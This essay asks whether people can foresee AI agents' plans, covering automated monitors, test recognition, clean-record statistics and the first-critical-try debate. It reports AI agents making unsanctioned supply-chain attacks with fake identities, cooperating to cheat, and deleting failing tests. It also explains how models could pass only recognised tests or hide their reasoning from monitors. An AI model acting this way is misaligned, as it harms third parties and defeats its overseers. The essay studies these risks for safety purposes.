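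AI reviewers also miss a great deal. Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on its website and found that an automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of them before release. That would have been an improvement, since the bugs had got past some of its best engineers, but the other two-thirds would still have reached users.

Review can become a formality when reviewers expect few errors, as an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* shows. The reviewers, apparently language models, checked drafts of which 30 percent were wrong. When told the true error rate, they looked something up in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figure reached the client. When told the rate was 3 percent, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5 percent of the drafts reached the client with a wrong figure. Whenever reviewers looked up a line that exposed the error, they corrected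 it.

Anthropic relies on automated review to supervise its agents. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that an automated monitor checks every agent action on the platform before it takes effect, usually within seconds. In August, the monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reads records of past agent actions and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, which sends only about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to people. Automated review is fast enough to keep up with the agents, but people depend on it to pick out the cases that need their attention.

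An AI's summary can still count as human foresight. People who read a useful summary learn what the agents are trying to do and how, so they can check it against the records and choose a countermeasure before the plan takes effect. A manager who reads such a report from an employee has foreseen the kind of plan it is, even though the employee read the records. Running a second copy of Deep Blue, by contrast, would have shown its programmers its next move but not why the move was good.

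But if the summary leaves out a plan, its readers won't foresee that plan, and they can't tell whether a problem was omitted or there was none to report. They could test the summariser by planting known problems in the records, although *Counting the Bandages* warns that planted errors can make reviewers look better at finding mistakes than they are. Using a different model for the summaries would also help, because a copy of the agent may have the same blind spots.

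### Slowing AI down where it matters

Even if AI thinks much faster than people, developers can let it work freely on drafts and experiments but require human approval before it does something irreversible. This need not take many people. If AI made a billion decisions a month and one in 47,000 needed a minute of someone's time, two or three people could do the work. If one in a thousand did, it would take about a hundred. Deciding beforehand which actions are important is harder, because a plan made up of steps that each look trivial would never reach the people giving approval.

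People can also supervise how AI works without reading everything it produces. During the Bun translation, Sumner found that the agents were replacing code that caused errors with empty placeholders and writing long comments to justify these workarounds. He told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem disappeared within hours. He was looking for signs of trouble in a project he understood well, and the agents were not trying to hide anything from him.

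Slowing AI down also gives up some of what makes it transformative. If people still do a tenth of the work, no faster than before, the whole project can't go more than ten times as fast. A company whose rivals skip reviews will be tempted to skip them too. The company that He and colleagues studied eventually started sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, which reduced the wait for human reviewers. Anthropic favours having the option to slow AI development as a whole, but thinks that a pause by one company would mainly change who was in the lead.

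### Which plans speed hides

Many plans depend on things AI can't speed up. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay on AI that modestly exceeds people at most work, points out that a customer support agent can talk only as fast as the customer. Anthropic adds that greater intelligence can't make an election happen before the constitution allows or reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

Suppose a plan would take people 100 days, and AI does part of it 50 times as fast. The time it takes depends mostly on the rest:

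| Share of the plan that AI can't speed up | Time the plan takes |
|---|---|
| None | 2 days |
| 10 percent | About 12 days |
| 50 percent | 51 days |
| 90 percent | About 90 days |

Speed hides plans that AI can carry out entirely on computers, such as breaking into a network, copying itself to other machines or making thousands of small changes to a program. It does much less to hide a plan that needs a new factory, a court ruling or the trust of a foreign government. Such plans take long enough for people to notice and respond, if somebody is watching. OpenAI took nine days to learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

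Running many copies of an AI can shorten some of the waiting for human reactions. Persuading one voter may take fifteen minutes, but a million copies could talk to a million voters in the same fifteen minutes. Slow human reactions give more protection when steps must happen in sequence, as when a business partner wants to see several promises kept before agreeing to a larger deal.

A plan could also combine slow preparation with a fast attack. An AI system might spend months renting servers and gaining access to other computers, then use them all within minutes. People would have months to foresee the attack, if they could tell the preparations from ordinary work, but almost no time once it began.

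## The reply that there are too few observations to predict from

According to this reply, people will have too little experience of early transformative AI to predict it, even if it is close to them in ability. Even with unlimited time, a detective predicts a burglar's next move largely from what burglars have done before. More reviewers or a slower AI would relieve a shortage of time, but neither would help much if people had never seen a comparable system and didn't know what to look for.

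### What nobody has observed

Nobody has studied an agent that is modestly better than people at strategy in general. Governments and large companies can outmanoeuvre any individual, but they consist of people, whose motives other people understand from their own experience. Chess programs outplay everyone at chess but can't do anything else. The AI systems of 2026 are the closest precedent available, but they were only about as good as experts at the strategic skills that researchers had measured well.

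Models also don't stay current for long. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026), one of the most careful studies of whether AI can recognise a test, was published in September 2026. The newest models it covered from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by then Anthropic had moved on to Mythos 5 and OpenAI to GPT-6 Astra. Some knowledge carries over, since the cheating that OpenAI described in o1 in 2024 was still a problem in GPT-5.6 Sol two years later. But a new model can do things that its predecessors never did.

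Finally, nobody can safely observe how a capable system behaves when it has a real chance to seize power. A developer can offer it a fake chance, or let a weak system try something hopeless. But if a capable system took a real chance, the developer might not be able to run another experiment. Slower progress would give people more time with each model, including the first modestly superhuman strategists, but it would not make this experiment any safer.

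### What a clean record proves

Suppose a developer gives an AI system 300 opportunities to misbehave and it takes none. The rule for clean audits in *Counting the Bandages* allows the developer to be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is at most about 1 percent.

A failure rate of 1 percent is still high for a system that makes many decisions. The table shows the chance of at least one failure and how much a longer record would help.

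| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still plausible | Chance of a failure in 100 decisions at that rate | Chance in 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% | Almost 100% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 10% |

These are worst cases, and the true failure rate might be zero. Someone might start by considering every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. After 300 trials without a failure, they would put the chance of at least one failure in the next 100 trials at 100/401, or about 25 percent. Most people would start with a more favourable view of a system that its developers had trained to behave well.

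AI trials are cheap enough to run in large numbers. Anthropic, for example, reviewed 141,006 runs when it searched for break-ins. It is harder to ensure that inspectors notice the failures and that the trials resemble the real situation.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) manually reviews the transcripts of its published capability tests for cheating. It says that no model has cheated without being caught in those results, "to the best of our knowledge". It has to add that qualification because reviewers can miss cheating. If reviewers miss a random fifth of failures, 300 clean trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.25 percent instead of 1 percent, which makes little difference. But more trials won't help if reviewers miss exactly those failures that an AI has deliberately hidden.

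Now suppose a system behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests in ten. Only 30 of the 300 trials then provide evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and the highest plausible failure rate rises from 1 percent to nearly 10 percent. If it recognises every test, its clean record is compatible with any failure rate.

### Whether AI can recognise a test

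Li and colleagues collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, such as coding sessions and chatbot conversations. They asked 12 models up to five questions about whether each transcript came from a test. A transcript's score was the share of a model's answers that pointed to a test. They used these scores to estimate how often a model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Random guessing would give a result of 0.5, and perfect judgment would give 1.

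The models' scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family did best. Anthropic's scores rose from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Opus 4.6, and OpenAI's rose from 0.78 to 0.83. Part of their success may come from recognising the type of task, because the tests were mostly short questions and answers, while more of the real use was coding. Every model the researchers compared judged transcripts written by Claude to be more like real use, and the researchers adjusted their results for this.

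The study measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not how often they wonder about it unprompted. Other work that Li and colleagues cite suggests that models often wonder about it unprompted. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate at which the model voiced awareness of being tested rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. These figures are only a lower limit on how often the model was aware, because a model can notice a test without mentioning it.

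Researchers can also look for the distinction inside a model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in experiments on six models, a simple classifier could use a model's internal activity to separate tests from ordinary requests, scoring above 0.7 on the same scale. This alone doesn't show that the models act on the difference, but Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which strengthening or suppressing the internal signals linked to evaluation awareness changed the models' safety-related behaviour.

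A model may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation matters. Mythos 5 did the latter when it mistook the real internet for an exercise. Awareness of tests therefore makes their results less informative, but it doesn't always make a model look safer than it is.

Recognising most tests would not be enough for an AI that wanted to act only when the opportunity was real. Suppose a developer stages 1,000 fake opportunities to seize power, and the AI recognises 99 percent of them. If it takes every opportunity that looks real, the developer will catch it about ten times. To avoid this, the AI would have to wait until it was almost certain that an opportunity was real, and would probably let some real ones pass.

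Convincing fakes are difficult to make. A developer can leave a fake password file where an AI will find it, but can't easily fake control of a country's army. A participant in the online discussion of MIRI's *The Problem* compared this to building a satellite with one program for "test mode" and another for "launch mode", when the law allows engineers to run only the test program before launch. The participant thought developers probably couldn't build a convincing enough imitation of a real chance to take over. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that they could do it for weaker systems and improve their methods on those.

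### One model in two sets of tests

GPT-6 Astra shows how much a model's record can depend on the test. In Astra's system card, OpenAI reported that the model was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI also found it significantly less likely to make unauthorised transactions or get round controls in realistic browsing and office tasks. The software security company Socket's post *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's figures from one comparison, in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time and Astra never did.

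By contrast, AISI reported in September 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, that Astra carried out these unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people's programs rely on, so that the harm spreads to everyone who uses it. According to Socket, OpenAI's system card also describes independent tests in which Astra created fake identities and attempted simulated supply-chain attacks on people who maintain open-source software.

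Both sets of results can be correct, because they describe different situations. If OpenAI's zero had come from 300 trials, it would have supported an upper limit of 1 percent, but only for situations like OpenAI's test.

AISI's finding doesn't necessarily mean that Astra was more inclined to attack. Astra is a much better hacker than Sol and may have noticed opportunities that earlier models missed. It may also have suspected that the targets weren't real, but such suspicions are sometimes wrong. In AISI's incident, agents in a set of 122 test runs took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

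The simulations also count in favour of predictability. Someone who had read only OpenAI's results might not have expected this kind of attack from Astra, but after the simulations a security team could watch for it. Observation can add to the list of expected plans, but only if somebody thinks of the right situation to test.

### The first critical try

MIRI argues in *The Problem* that many of the difficulties in aligning a superintelligence don't appear in systems weak enough to be safe. Developers would therefore have to solve them on the "first critical try", the first time a system could do irreversible harm, when nobody could learn from a failure.

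Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, shows that this is less alarming on its own than it sounds. Taking a sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try, because a drinker killed by poison can't learn from the mistake, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. People also succeed at some difficult things on the first attempt, such as landing on the moon, by learning enough from less dangerous work beforehand. The argument therefore also needs the claim that people can't learn enough about dangerous AI from safer cases.

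Carlsmith connects the first critical try to the first time AI systems have a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they try. He distinguishes four forms of it:

| Form | What would be enough for a takeover | Prospects for avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent tries | Good enough to aim for, by keeping the rest of the world strong relative to each agent |
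| Coordination | Several agents work together | Harder, because people may need some AI agents to restrain others |
| Short-term correlation | Many agents seek power at about the same time, without coordinating | Harder still, because preventing communication isn't enough |
| Long-term correlation | Many agents seek power over a longer period, without coordinating | Easier than the short-term form, because people have time to correct each case |

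Testing a single agent reveals little about most of these. OpenAI could have tested its agents one at a time for years without seeing hundreds of them help one another cheat. For near-human-level systems that exist in enormous numbers, group behaviour may matter most, and it is harder to recreate in a laboratory.

Carlsmith points out that people won't necessarily know when the first critical try is happening. There may not be a definite moment, because each new system might have a slightly better chance of taking over than the one before. An AI that acted on a 1 percent chance would probably fail and give people a warning, but they would see no attempts from a more patient AI until its chances were good.

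### Raising dragons

In the 2025 discussion of *The Problem*, Yudkowsky and Shlegeris argued about the first critical try. Shlegeris said that the argument depended on fast progress, because gradual progress would give people time to work on weaker versions of the same problems.

Yudkowsky replied by comparing AI to a dragon growing up in a city. Its keepers can learn a great deal while it is small, but they have to apply those lessons correctly on the first try to a dragon that can defeat the army and burn the city down. It makes no difference whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow up, or whether there are a hundred dragons with different owners, because the keepers still have to go from dragons small enough that they can recover from mistakes to dragons so powerful that they can't.

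Shlegeris agreed that nobody could remove all the risk, but he said the comparison gave no reason to think the lessons would *probably* fail, since a machine that works in America usually works in Australia too. He also separated two changes that the dragon comparison combines. As AI improves, it may begin plotting against people, and its plots may at some point become good enough to succeed. He saw no strong reason to expect both changes at similar levels of ability. People are clever enough to plot against one another, for example, but no individual can overpower humanity.

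If plotting starts early, researchers can study it, try remedies and see whether they work. If it starts only after AI is far better than people at everything, developers will first have very capable systems that aren't plotting and can help them. The danger is greatest if AI starts plotting at about the same time as it becomes far better than people at everything, which is more likely if progress is fast. Another participant objected that later systems will be more capable than the very weak plotters researchers study, and that this difference is important.

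Yudkowsky answered with a hypothetical example in which 24 things change between the conditions where people survive a failure and those where they don't. Twelve of the changes show early signs, which researchers notice. The researchers imagine another six and deliberately reproduce them in experiments. Nobody foresees the remaining six. Two-thirds of the researchers' solutions still work after those six changes, but the other third fail and everyone dies.

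The example doesn't require especially fragile solutions. If each of the six changes is equally likely to break a solution, independently of the others, a solution with a two-thirds chance of surviving all six has about a 93 percent chance of surviving each one. The example depends mostly on the assumption that so many changes arrive together before anyone can adapt.

Shlegeris questioned that assumption, because machine learning doesn't normally produce so many abrupt changes. More generally, he said that people don't make a strong argument just by pointing out that safety measures must work when some condition X is true but can be tested only when X is false. He said they also have to explain what about X would make the measures fail.

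Shlegeris thought the frightening possibility was that, by the time AI could take over, it would already be working against its overseers. It would then misbehave only when it expected to succeed, so its earlier good behaviour would be very little evidence of what it would do later. Without that hostility, he saw much less reason for things to go wrong at that point. He wanted developers to make sure that AI wasn't working against them before it became powerful enough to take over.

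Yudkowsky listed some other changes he had in mind. AI might become smarter than any individual and then smarter than humanity as a whole, each generation of AI might write the next, and AI might gain options it never had in training. He asked whether Shlegeris expected these changes to arrive comfortably far apart, while failures were still survivable. He also noted that existing methods were already failing, since Anthropic's Sonnet models sometimes deleted tests that their code failed.

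Shlegeris replied that this kind of cheating was a poor example of a surprise, because many people, including Yudkowsky, had predicted it years before. He said he would start to expect surprises at every stage if each tenfold increase in effective computing power kept producing very strange behaviour that researchers couldn't find in weaker models even when they looked for it. Yudkowsky answered that what matters is only what people actually discover in weaker models, not what they could have discovered.

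Shlegeris and Yudkowsky would probably judge the agents' cooperation in the Hugging Face breach differently. OpenAI thinks the cooperation carried over from training agents to work in teams, so researchers might have found it in weaker models with similar training. By Shlegeris's standard, then, it may not have depended on a new level of ability. But it was a miss by Yudkowsky's standard, because OpenAI didn't find it in time.

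### Learning something and learning enough

Critics have often read Yudkowsky as saying that experiments on weaker AI teach nothing. Christiano accused him of switching between that claim and the more reasonable one that people must succeed on the first critical try. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) says clearly that people learn from weaker systems, and asks whether they learn enough.

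His example is the Mars Observer, a space probe that NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel vapour leaked through a valve and built up in the pipes during the 11-month flight, then exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had flown earlier probes, knew the relevant physics and could test parts in a vacuum chamber, but no test on Earth had reproduced 11 months of leaking fuel in zero gravity.

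Prediction is also harder when a system can reason about its situation, because it can choose differently when conditions change. Yudkowsky compares this to testing whether someone can be trusted with a billion dollars by lending them ten dollars. The same person who would steal the billion can work out that ten dollars isn't worth stealing.

His example of France in 1940 bears most directly on foresight. The French built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along much of their border, but left gaps where they thought an invasion would be slow. They thought an attack through the Ardennes forest would take at least three days, and more likely a week, which would leave time to bring up troops. They also ignored some war games suggesting that Germany might get through. The German army crossed the forest faster than the French had planned for, and France fell.

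The French foresaw an attack through the Ardennes but misjudged its speed, so their countermeasure failed. People securing an AI system could make the same mistake if they correctly predicted that it would try to copy itself but assumed it would need a week when it needed only an hour. They would be more likely to make this mistake if they estimated its speed from tests of weaker systems.

These cases show that careful people can be wrong about new conditions, but not how often. Yudkowsky chose failures, but there were also successes, such as the moon landings. He argues that engineers understood spacecraft far better than anyone understands the inside of a modern AI, which is a good reason to expect more failures with AI. But we can't infer from it whether the lessons from weaker systems have a 30 percent or a 90 percent chance of carrying over.

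### Whether every safeguard must hold

In Yudkowsky's example, everyone dies even though two-thirds of the solutions work. One participant in the discussion objected that two-thirds should be plenty. If several monitors watch an AI for signs of a plot, the developer can switch it off when any one raises the alarm, so the AI has to get past them all.

Suppose three safeguards fail independently, and each has a two-thirds chance of still working under the new conditions. The chance that all three work is (2/3)³, or 30 percent, and the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1/3)³, or 96 percent. With six safeguards, those chances fall to 9 percent and rise to 99.9 percent, respectively. Having more safeguards therefore makes people much safer if one is enough, but much less safe if all of them are necessary.

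The right figure depends on what the safeguards do. If three monitors look for the same break-in, one can catch what another misses. But if one safeguard protects passwords, another prevents the AI from manipulating staff and a third controls access to weapons, an attacker may need only one of them to fail. Real defences will probably combine both arrangements. If there are three routes to a catastrophe and two safeguards on each, the probability that every route has at least one working safeguard is (8/9)³, or about 70 percent. This again depends on people having listed all the routes, because a fourth that nobody foresaw would have no safeguards.

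Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a strategy closer to the case where one success is enough. It compares safeguards to the bumpers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers would accept that they might build a misaligned model, and would focus on catching and correcting the problem.

But safeguards are unlikely to fail independently. If several monitors all read a model's written reasoning, a model that stopped writing down its real reasons could get past all of them. In the extreme case where the three safeguards always fail together, the chance that at least one works is 67 percent, the same as for a single safeguard. OpenAI concluded from its work on Astra that it needed ways to check a model's alignment beyond reading its reasoning.

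The correction can also fail. NASA designed its Viking 1 Mars lander to receive software updates by radio so that engineers could fix unforeseen problems. In 1982, they sent an update to protect its battery and accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. They could then no longer send an update to fix the mistake, and they lost the lander. Yudkowsky tells this story to show that a plan for correcting mistakes doesn't turn a one-shot problem into an ordinary one. Such a plan can still greatly improve the odds, as radio updates do for spacecraft.

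### How much data AI supplies

People predict human adversaries from far less evidence than researchers can gather about an AI. An intelligence service may have only a few dozen important decisions from which to judge a foreign leader, and it can't rerun them with one detail changed. Researchers can do this with an AI model a thousand times. They can also read what it writes as it reasons, examine its internal activity and compare it with weaker versions. Shlegeris similarly argued that people who could breed the dragons for years and watch which ones plotted would have a good chance of ending up with dragons that didn't, and AI developers have better tools than breeders.

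People can run a model a million times, which is probably the best answer to the complaint that models are too new to understand. A month of doing so may teach them more about the model's habits than decades of watching teach an intelligence service about a rival government. But the service starts out knowing that the foreign leader is human, and so has a rough idea of what the leader might want and fear. AI researchers need some of their extra data to make up for lacking that knowledge.

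Millions of runs also contain fewer independent observations than they seem to. They can show very precisely what one model does in one kind of situation, but they are still a single example of a model. Suppose five models in a row have never shown a certain dangerous habit in testing. If we start by treating every possible share of models with the habit as equally likely, the chance that the sixth has it is 1/7, or about 14 percent, and a million more runs of the first five without the habit would not change this.

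That estimate is crude, because developers don't draw models at random. When they train a new model much as they trained the last one, it is more likely to behave similarly. When they change the training, as OpenAI did by teaching agents to work in teams, the older models become a worse guide to the new one. People who know what has changed can focus their tests on it, which helps them foresee problems in a way that a count of clean runs doesn't capture.

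Copies of one model raise a similar problem. Because they are nearly identical, a developer can learn something about all of them by observing how one behaves in a situation. But a situation that turns one copy against its overseers may turn the rest too. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggested that almost any outside event could alert enough agents to start seeking power at once. They would not need to exchange messages, so monitoring only their communication would reveal nothing unusual until they acted.
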